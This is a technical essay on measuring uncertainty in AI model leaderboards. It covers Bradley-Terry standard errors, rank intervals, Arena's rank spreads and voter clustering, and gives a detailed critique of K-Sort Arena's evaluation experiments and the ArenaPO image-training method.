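Separating voter noise from uncertainty about capability doesn't require a prior. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes, reported with standard errors, does it too. For two models that meet only each other, the standard error of the estimated gap after n votes is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Here p is the chance that A wins a vote, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single result, which doesn't change with the number of votes. The standard error, like σ, falls as n grows. Kovuru and Jannu calculate that for evenly matched models, the 95% interval on the Elo scale is ±68 points after 100 votes and ±22 after 1,000.

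With more than a handful of votes, the two approaches give nearly the same uncertainty. Under TrueSkill's default settings, the prior contains slightly less information than one vote against an equally strong model whose rating is well established. The prior helps mainly at the very start. A model that has won all its votes has no finite Bradley-Terry score, because raising the score always improves the fit. Kovuru and Jannu add a small penalty on extreme scores, which acts like a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 5,500 Elo points. They also withhold an agent's fitted rating until the agent has 30 rated comparisons.

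Standard errors are commonly computed with either the bootstrap or the sandwich estimator. The bootstrap resamples the recorded votes at random, allowing repeats, and refits the scores. After many repetitions, the spread of the refitted scores shows how much they depend on which votes were collected. The sandwich estimator is a formula that uses the actual differences between results and forecasts. Unlike the textbook formula, it does not require the Bradley-Terry rule to be correct. Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations and preferred the sandwich estimator because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. In further simulations, its intervals contained the true score about as often as intended, regardless of the number of models.

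Neither method detects a taste that voters share, because every resample contains it. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* makes the same point about distortions in scores from AI judges.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle a rank

One model can be very likely better than another even when their intervals overlap, though readers often treat such models as tied. In the table, the intervals of A and C overlap between 29.0 and 29.2, yet C has only a 0.5% chance of being the better model. For C to be better, A's estimate would have to be too high and C's too low, and two large errors in opposite directions are much less likely than one. The observed gap between them is 1.8 ± 1.39. This interval excludes zero because it is only √2 times as wide as each estimate's interval of ±0.98, rather than twice as wide.

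A model's rank depends on every other model in the list. Suppose 45 models are all equally good, and an arena tests each pair at the 95% level. Each model takes part in 44 tests, and on average about two of them will wrongly show a difference. The whole table will contain about 50 of these false differences. An arena that builds ranks from these tests will place some models above others even though all of them are equally good.

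The remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test when there are many. Holm's procedure does this by checking the p-values in order, starting with the smallest. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equal. To keep the chance of any false positive across 44 tests at or below 5%, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/44, the next below 0.05/43, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A model's rank interval comes from counting how many others are demonstrably better or worse. If 6 of the other 44 models are demonstrably better and 30 are demonstrably worse, its rank lies between 7 and 15.

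How much correction a leaderboard needs depends on how people use it. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes marginal coverage, where each interval has a 95% chance of containing its model's true rank, from simultaneous coverage, where there is a 95% chance that every interval does. Marginal coverage suits a developer who wants to know where a particular model stands. A reader who looks at whichever model is on top needs simultaneous coverage, because marginal coverage is not guaranteed for a model selected by its rank.

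*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) constructs both marginal and simultaneous intervals. A marginal interval uses only the comparisons that involve one model, while a simultaneous interval uses every pair. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) avoids some of the extra width of simultaneous intervals by estimating how large the biggest error among all the pairs is likely to be, taking into account that comparisons sharing a model tend to be wrong together.

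### What Arena publishes

According to a help page from Arena (2026), the company's leaderboards list a rank, a rank spread, a score with its margin of error and the number of votes. The rank simply orders the Bradley-Terry scores, with no deduction for uncertainty. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the 95% intervals allow:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
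- worst rank = 1 + the number of models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

LMArena introduced this format in November 2025. Before then, it published only each model's best rank, which favoured new models with wide intervals. K-Sort Arena's conservative score does the opposite. In the example, the untested D would be joint first under LMArena's old rule but is last under the conservative score.

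Rank spreads can be very conservative. All four models in the table would have a spread of 1 to 4, even though C has less than a 1% chance of being best. LMArena's post also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which counts too many pairs as ties. In one set of Arena votes, OpenAI's o3 had a spread of 2 to 7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 4 to 8. These spreads overlap even though the models' score intervals do not, since o3's begins at 1076 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's ends at 1070. A spread of 2 to 7 means only that five models might change places with o3, and it doesn't identify them.

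Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records how the intervals have changed. In July 2025 Arena replaced the bootstrap with a closed-form formula that gave nearly the same results with far less computation. It also began to give less weight to comparisons that occur often, so that popular models don't dominate the fit. This widened the intervals and produced more ties, since many votes now count for less. In May 2026 Arena began to include votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so the fit now corrects for both tendencies.

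Since September 2025, the company has also removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. Chiang and colleagues tested an early filter of this kind on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. At its stricter setting, the filter caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one normal user.

When luck may have inflated a new model's score, Arena labels the score rather than lowering it. If a model was tested anonymously before its release, its score is marked "preliminary" until enough votes have arrived after the release. The developer didn't use these later votes to decide which version to release, so that choice doesn't bias them. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval scores for models still waiting for votes. These scores come from reward models, which are AI systems that predict human preferences and, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*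 (2026), are based on millions of earlier votes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the ranking code and a fraction of the data are public, so outsiders can check the calculations.

### Testing rank intervals

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested whether rank intervals contain the true ranks. They simulated benchmark scores for 10 or 30 models whose true scores were known and sometimes exactly tied. They compared intervals based on Holm's procedure with intervals from a common shortcut, which is to resample the data many times, rank the models each time and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks.

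| Method | Coverage without ties | Coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled ranks | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Holm's procedure | 99.9% | 98.4% |

Resampling fails with ties because it treats the observed order as the true order. If ten models are equally good, the correct rank interval for each is 1 to 10. But one of them will finish last in the recorded data by chance, and because every resample is drawn from that data, the model will rarely come first and its interval will leave out the top ranks. The experiment used scores on shared test items, not human votes, but ranks resampled from votes have the same weakness. Exact ties may be rare among real models, but near-ties are common, and limited data can't distinguish the two. Holm's procedure gives safer intervals, though Neuhof and Benjamini acknowledge that they are somewhat wider than necessary.

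Arena's rank spread doesn't use resampled ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini compared their method with it on a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each. Their interval matched the rank spread for 23 models, was wider for 21, and was narrower for one. Most of the differences were a place or two at either end, but Claude Sonnet 4's range grew from 27–32 under Arena's method to 25–35 under theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place under both methods.

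The match is close even though Arena makes no explicit correction for the number of comparisons, because the overlap rule implicitly makes one. For two equally wide intervals to separate, the gap between their estimates has to be 2.77 standard errors of the difference, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary test. That is about as strict as correcting for nine comparisons. The threshold falls towards 1.96 if one interval is much wider than the other, so the protection is weakest when a new model is compared with established ones.

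The single narrower interval shows that a difference between two models can be detectable even when their score intervals overlap. Magistral Medium, in last place, had a score interval of 878 to 903, and Mistral Small 3.1, two places above it, had 900 to 920. Because these overlap, Magistral's rank spread was 43 to 45. Neuhof and Benjamini's method found enough evidence that Mistral Small was better and narrowed the spread to 44 to 45. Yet the method's rank interval for Mistral Small still included last place. The method corrects each model's comparisons separately, so it can find a difference between two models when computing one model's interval but not when computing the other's. Intervals with simultaneous coverage avoid this inconsistency because they use a single result for each pair.

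### When one person casts many votes

All the standard errors so far treat votes as independent, but votes by the same person usually aren't, because a voter who likes detailed answers will keep favouring the models that give them. A thousand votes from twenty people therefore contain less information about the population of voters than a thousand votes from a thousand people.

Several votes from the same person increase the variance of the winner's share by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, as several votes on the same outputs do, but here m is the number of votes per person and r is the correlation between them. For two equally good models, a thousand votes from a thousand people give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If twenty people cast 50 votes each and r = 0.1, the factor is 5.9 and the standard error is 3.8 points, about the same as with 170 independent votes.

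An arena can correct for this without knowing r, by clustering the votes by voter. First add up the surprises for each voter, where a surprise is the result of a vote minus its forecast. If a person's votes are independent, positive and negative surprises mostly cancel out. If the person has a consistent leaning, they accumulate. For the share of votes won between two models, the clustered standard error is

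$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G} u_g^2}$$

where n is the number of votes, G is the number of voters and u is one voter's total surprise.

Suppose four people each vote ten times. Two of them choose model A eight times and the other two choose it twice, so A wins half of the 40 votes. With a forecast of 0.5 for every vote, each person is expected to choose A five times, so the four differences from the forecast are +3, +3, −3 and −3. The estimate is still 50%, but the formula gives it a standard error of 17 percentage points, compared with 8 if the votes were independent.

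Kovuru and Jannu use the same correction for a whole leaderboard, and publish no interval unless there are more voters than models. If three people had cast the 211 votes in their example, they would have published the five ratings without intervals. A few voters can't show how much voters in general differ, and the formula might produce an interval that is far too narrow.

The correction matters less on a large public site. Chatbot Arena's early users cast an average of 2.7 votes each. If everyone cast exactly that many and r were 0.1, the intervals would need to be only 8% wider, though a few very active users would raise that figure. Arena's description of its closed-form intervals covers the weights on comparisons but doesn't mention clustering by voter.

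Individual voters' leanings affect a ranking more when the voters are a small expert panel. Zhao and colleagues recruited 102 researchers for the first phase of SciArena and calculated confidence intervals from 100 bootstrap resamples. To account for each researcher's leanings, a bootstrap has to draw whole researchers, with all their votes, instead of single votes. It also needs more than 100 resamples, because with only 100, each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme resamples.

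K-Sort Arena's early votes also came from a panel. Its σ shrinks by the same amount whether the next vote comes from a new person or someone who has voted fifty times. Li and colleagues could check the effect of repeat voters by rerunning the updates on resampled sets of voters. If μ varied between sets by more than σ, the conservative score would subtract too little.

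## How K-Sort Arena's version has been tested

Li and colleagues tested K-Sort Arena mainly on simulated votes, because a simulation has a true order to compare the leaderboard with. In their main experiments, 50 models start without votes, each with a preset position from 1 to 50. The program decides every comparison from these positions, sometimes with errors added, and the ranking method receives only the results. A leaderboard's error is the average squared difference between each model's position on it and its preset position. One swapped pair of neighbours gives an error of 2/50, or 0.04. A run counts as converged only when the error reaches zero and stays there.

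The full system, with four outputs per round, converged after 716 rounds. Elo, with two outputs and random pairing, needed 11,692 comparisons, or 16.3 times as many. Each of the other experiments examined one part of the system.

| Part of the system | Result |
|---|---|
| Scoring (two outputs, no wrong results) | Probabilistic scoring converged after about 1,500 comparisons. Elo was still oscillating after 3,000. |
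| Scoring (two outputs, 5% of results wrong) | Probabilistic scoring converged after about 2,000 comparisons. Elo again failed to converge. |
| Number of outputs | Four outputs converged about twice as fast as two. Six cut the error faster at first but fluctuated later. |
| Choice of opponents (four outputs) | K-Sort Arena's rule was fastest. Random choice was still oscillating after 3,000 rounds, and matching on skill alone did not reliably settle the order. |
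| Adding a model to 50 ranked ones | The new model reached its place after about 30 comparisons. |

Li and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much these numbers depend on chance.

### What the 16.3-fold gain contains

The 16.3 figure is based on the number of voting rounds, but a round with four outputs takes more work and provides more information than a round with two. Other ways of counting give smaller gains.

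| Unit | K-Sort Arena | Elo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of voting | 716 | 11,692 | 16.3 |
| Outputs generated | 2,864 | 23,384 | 8.2 |
| Pairwise votes, at 3.6 per ranking | about 2,580 | 11,692 | 4.5 |
| Pairs in the rankings | 4,296 | 11,692 | 2.7 |

In the last row, each ranking counts as six pairs, the conversion Li and colleagues use. This overstates how much information K-Sort Arena's voters provided, because pairs from the same ranking are not independent. The third row accounts for that dependence, assuming normally distributed noise.

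The gain also comes from three changes combined: showing four outputs instead of two, scoring probabilistically, and choosing opponents differently. Showing four outputs accounts for a factor of about 2, well below the factor of 6 expected from Li and colleagues' theoretical count.

Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of opponents. When results follow the preset positions without error, two neighbouring models, such as those in 25th and 26th place, have the same results against the other 48, so only a direct comparison can show which is better. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, of which 49 are neighbours. If the program picks pairs at random, it takes about 5,500 comparisons on average before every neighbouring pair has met, so even a perfect scoring method would need thousands. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the headline run contained wrong results. If it didn't, random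 pairing alone could explain nearly half of Elo's 11,692.

The same arithmetic makes the scoring test hard to interpret. After 1,500 random pairings, about 14 of the 49 neighbouring pairs would not have met, so the probabilistic run almost certainly used K-Sort Arena's own matchmaking. Li and colleagues don't say how they chose pairs for the Elo run. If they chose at random, there was only about a 1% chance that all neighbours had met within 3,000 comparisons, so the run would probably have failed with any scoring method.

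The matchmaking experiment also suggests that the choice of opponents matters more than the scoring method. When voters ranked four outputs per round from randomly chosen models, the order had not settled after 3,000 rounds, or 18,000 pairs. If this run used probabilistic scoring, as the design implies, it did no better per pair than Elo with random pairing.

Also, 1,500 comparisons is not a small number when every result is correct. Comparing every pair once takes 1,225, and counting wins then gives the exact order. Binary insertion, a standard sorting method, needs at most 237. These methods would handle noisy votes badly, but the error-free test doesn't measure how well a method handles noise.

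### Elo as the baseline

When Li and colleagues published K-Sort Arena in August 2024, Chatbot Arena had already replaced Elo with a Bradley-Terry fit, and random pairing with closer matches. The baseline therefore resembles Chatbot Arena in its early months more than the version in use at the time.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) notes that people often think of Elo as an incremental way of fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The K-Sort Arena experiments compare a Bayesian update with Elo, so they test it against a rough approximation to Bradley-Terry rather than the full fit. The K-Sort Arena paper also gives no value for Elo's step constant, so readers can't tell whether a smaller one would have stopped the oscillation.

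A Bradley-Terry fit would probably have done well in the error-free simulation. With a very small penalty on extreme scores, the fit matches every recorded result, so it has the right order once every model has been compared with its neighbours in the true ranking. Given the votes from K-Sort Arena's own run, it should have reached the right order at about the same time as K-Sort Arena's method, or earlier. A fair comparison of the scoring methods would give both the same votes, including wrong ones, and the same rule for choosing opponents.

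### What the simulated noise leaves out

In the noisy version of the scoring test, each result had a 5% chance of contradicting the preset positions. This is equivalent to voters flipping a coin one time in ten, whereas K-Sort Arena's formulas assume normally distributed noise. In the simulation, the 20th model beat the 21st in 95% of comparisons, as often as it beat the 50th.

Adjacent models on the real leaderboard are much harder to separate. *K-Sort Eval* includes the platform's leaderboard of 15 September 2025, which lists 36 image models with estimates from 18.15 to 33.20. The average gap between adjacent models is 0.43 points. With TrueSkill's β of 4.17, the better of two models that far apart would win only 53% of votes. By Lee's formula, confirming such a small preference takes about 3,100 direct votes, compared with about 13 for a 95% preference.

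If the image leaderboard's σ values are right, about 12 of its 35 neighbouring pairs are probably in the wrong order, even though it used more than 1,800 votes. In simulation, the system needed only 716 votes to put 50 models in perfect order.

None of the published experiments varies β or tests whether σ is the right size. The main simulations couldn't be used to check σ because they give each model a true position but no true capability on the scale of μ. With error-free results, the capabilities that best fit the votes would be infinitely far apart. The estimates would keep spreading as votes came in, while σ kept shrinking, which would wrongly suggest that they were converging.

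A more useful simulation would draw 50 capabilities from a bell curve and generate votes with a known β. If σ is right, about 95% of the intervals μ ± 1.96σ should contain the true capability. This test would expose the double counting of pairs in a ranking. Repeating it with the wrong β in the update would show how much an error in β matters. Real votes could be checked in a similar way against the forecasts behind each update, since outputs given a 70% chance of winning should win 70% of the time.

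### How K-Sort Arena chooses opponents

Each round starts with the model that has taken part in the fewest comparisons, which Li and colleagues call the pivot. The system then picks three opponents for it. Li and colleagues want opponents of similar strength, because lopsided contests provide little information, but they also want the pivot to meet models it has seldom faced. They borrow a method from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. The upper confidence bound method gives each machine a bonus that shrinks as the gambler plays it more often. K-Sort Arena treats each pair of models as a machine and gives it the value

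$$U(i,q) = |S_i - S_q| + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_{iq}}}$$

Here S is the conservative score, n is the total number of comparisons so far, and n_iq is the number between models i and q. The system picks the three opponents with the largest U.

The printed formula contradicts the stated aim, because a larger gap in scores makes U larger. FLUX.1-dev ranked fifth on the September 2025 leaderboard, with a score of 28.83. If it had been compared with every other model about 17 times, out of 10,800 comparisons in all, the bonus would be about 0.74 for every opponent. FLUX.1-pro, only 0.07 points away, would get a U of 0.81. SDXL-Deepcache, in last place and 12.67 points away, would get 13.41, so the formula would pair FLUX.1-dev with the lowest-ranked model.

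A minus sign before the gap would fix this. FLUX.1-pro would get 0.67 and SDXL-Deepcache −11.93. A model 2 points away that had been compared with FLUX.1-dev only once would get 1.05 and rank above both, which matches the description in the text. The corresponding term in *K-Sort Eval*, by Li and colleagues, does have a minus sign, so it favours groups of opponents whose estimates are close to the new model's.

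The live platform probably doesn't follow the printed formula either. If it did, most opponents would come from the top and bottom of the leaderboard, and those models would collect several times as many comparisons as the ones in the middle. But Li and colleagues chart the number of comparisons per model in their supplement and describe the comparisons as balanced. They have released the code that chooses opponents, in matchmaker.py and matchmaker_video.py, so readers can check the sign there.

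With either sign, the formula gives an infinite bonus to any pair of models that hasn't been compared. If the code follows the formula here, every pair has to be compared once before the score gap has any effect. Covering every pair of fifty models would take at least 205 four-way rounds, more than a quarter of the 716 in the headline run.

The supplement also offers a proof that the bandit method is better than random choice. It uses the standard result that regret, the total reward a gambler loses by not always playing the best machine, grows only logarithmically under the upper confidence bound method but linearly under random choice. The theorem requires each machine's rewards to come from a fixed distribution between 0 and 1, but the value of comparing two models falls as their order becomes clear. An arena also has a different aim from a gambler. Low regret means playing the best machine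 nearly all the time, whereas an arena that gave nearly all its votes to one pair could not rank the other models. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the matchmaking than the proof is.

### Placing a new model in about 30 comparisons

In the newcomer test, the new model starts in 51st place, and its correct place is 31st. A model without comparisons becomes the pivot, so it takes part in every round at first. Choosing the pivot at random slowed the new model's climb, and choosing the opponents at random as well slowed it further.

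Thirty rounds are enough to place a new model when results nearly always follow the true order. Without any errors, a binary search would need six pairwise comparisons. Under normal noise, 30 rounds would give only a rough position, which is still useful for deciding whether to collect more votes on the model. With TrueSkill's settings and well-established opponents of similar strength, an exact calculation would leave σ at about 1.0 after 30 rounds, so the 95% interval would be almost 4 points wide. In the middle of the September 2025 image leaderboard, an interval that wide contains the estimates of eight other models.

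On a platform this small, the pivot rule would make a newcomer's early position depend heavily on who was voting at the time. Each model had been in about 200 rounds by September 2025, so a newcomer would appear in nearly every round of its type until it caught up.

### Votes on the live platform

By August 2024, Li and colleagues had collected over 1,000 expert votes on image and video models during internal testing. *K-Sort Eval* later reported more than 1,800 votes on 35 image models and more than 700 on 14 video models. The platform had opened to the public by then, but Li and colleagues don't report how many of the later votes came from experts.

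These totals imply roughly 115 votes a month between August 2024 and September 2025. Li and colleagues describe the leaderboard as updating in real time, but in November 2025 their repository showed the latest update as about two months old.

The voting guidelines affect what the scores mean. For images, they weight photorealism at 30%, matching the requested objects and people at 30%, style at 20%, and lighting and the absence of visible flaws at 10% each. A voter who follows them closely may mark down a good watercolour for not looking like a photograph, even if the prompt asked for a watercolour.

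In August 2024, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E led the image leaderboard, and FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.0 were the strongest open models. By September 2025, GPT-4o was first, with an estimate of 33.20, followed by FLUX-1.1-pro at 31.57. If the σ values are accurate, GPT-4o has a 94% chance of being the better model.

The video leaderboard shows how the choice of outputs can affect a score. OpenAI's Sora had no public interface at first, so Li and colleagues used sample videos that OpenAI had published. In September 2025 these samples had an estimated score of 37.42, compared with 35.61 for the released version of Sora. The gap may be due to differences between versions of the model, but a company is also likely to publish its best clips.

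### Using capability distributions to train image models

*Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses K-Sort Arena's method to train image generators. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of images that people have compared, making it more likely to produce images like the preferred one. Ordinary DPO treats narrow and overwhelming preferences alike. The paper's method, ArenaPO, estimates how much better the preferred image was and trains the model to favour it by a margin that grows with that estimate.

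The method first treats each comparison in the training data as a vote between the two models that made the images, and calculates μ and σ for every model. It then treats each image's quality as a random draw from its model's capability distribution. If w is the model behind the preferred image and l the model behind the other, the expected gap in quality is

$$Q = (\mu_w - \mu_l) + s\,V\!\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2$$

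where V is the function from the pairwise update.

This use of σ mixes up the two levels of the model. β represents the variation between images, but the formula for Q leaves it out. With enough votes, σ should approach zero, and the formula would then imply that every image from a given model is equally good.

The published σ values also seem to depend more on a software setting than on the images. All 13 models in one training set, Pick-a-Pic v2, have a σ of 0.77 or 0.78. Under the printed update and TrueSkill's β, σ would reach that level after about 90 votes per model, or fewer than 600 comparisons in total. A single training batch had 2,048 pairs, so σ should have fallen further. But TrueSkill's usual settings, as listed in scorio, a Python library for ranking models, add a small variance between games, which keeps σ from falling much below 0.8 however many votes are added. Li and colleagues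 say they followed K-Sort Arena's implementation, so the arena's code probably adds this variance too.

The table shows how the estimated gap changes when it includes variation between images. Both alternatives use TrueSkill's β. In one, all of β² comes from the images, and in the other, it is split equally between the images and the voters.

| Preferred model and rejected model | Published gap | All of β² from images | Half of β² from images |
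|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (28.21), HunyuanDiT (23.41) | 4.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 (22.80), Stable Diffusion 2 (22.67) | 0.9 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (22.97), VQ-Diffusion (26.59) | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The order of the three gaps stays the same, but their sizes depend heavily on how much of the noise comes from the images. Measuring that share would require repeated votes on the same images.

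ArenaPO still improved the trained models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beat every rival method on all five automatic measures when trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and tested on prompts from the same collection. On another set of prompts, its images scored higher on the measures than the original model's 79% of the time on average, but no human voters judged any of the results.

Most of the benefit came from having a margin at all. A fixed margin of 2 for every pair achieved 75 to 94% of ArenaPO's improvement over ordinary DPO, depending on the measure. On K-Sort Eval, which uses an AI judge, the original model scored 20.03, the fixed margin 21.16 and ArenaPO 21.63. K-Sort Eval stops collecting judgements when σ falls below 0.75, so the standard deviation of the difference between two scores is about 1.06. On that basis, ArenaPO has only about a 67% chance of being better than the fixed margin.
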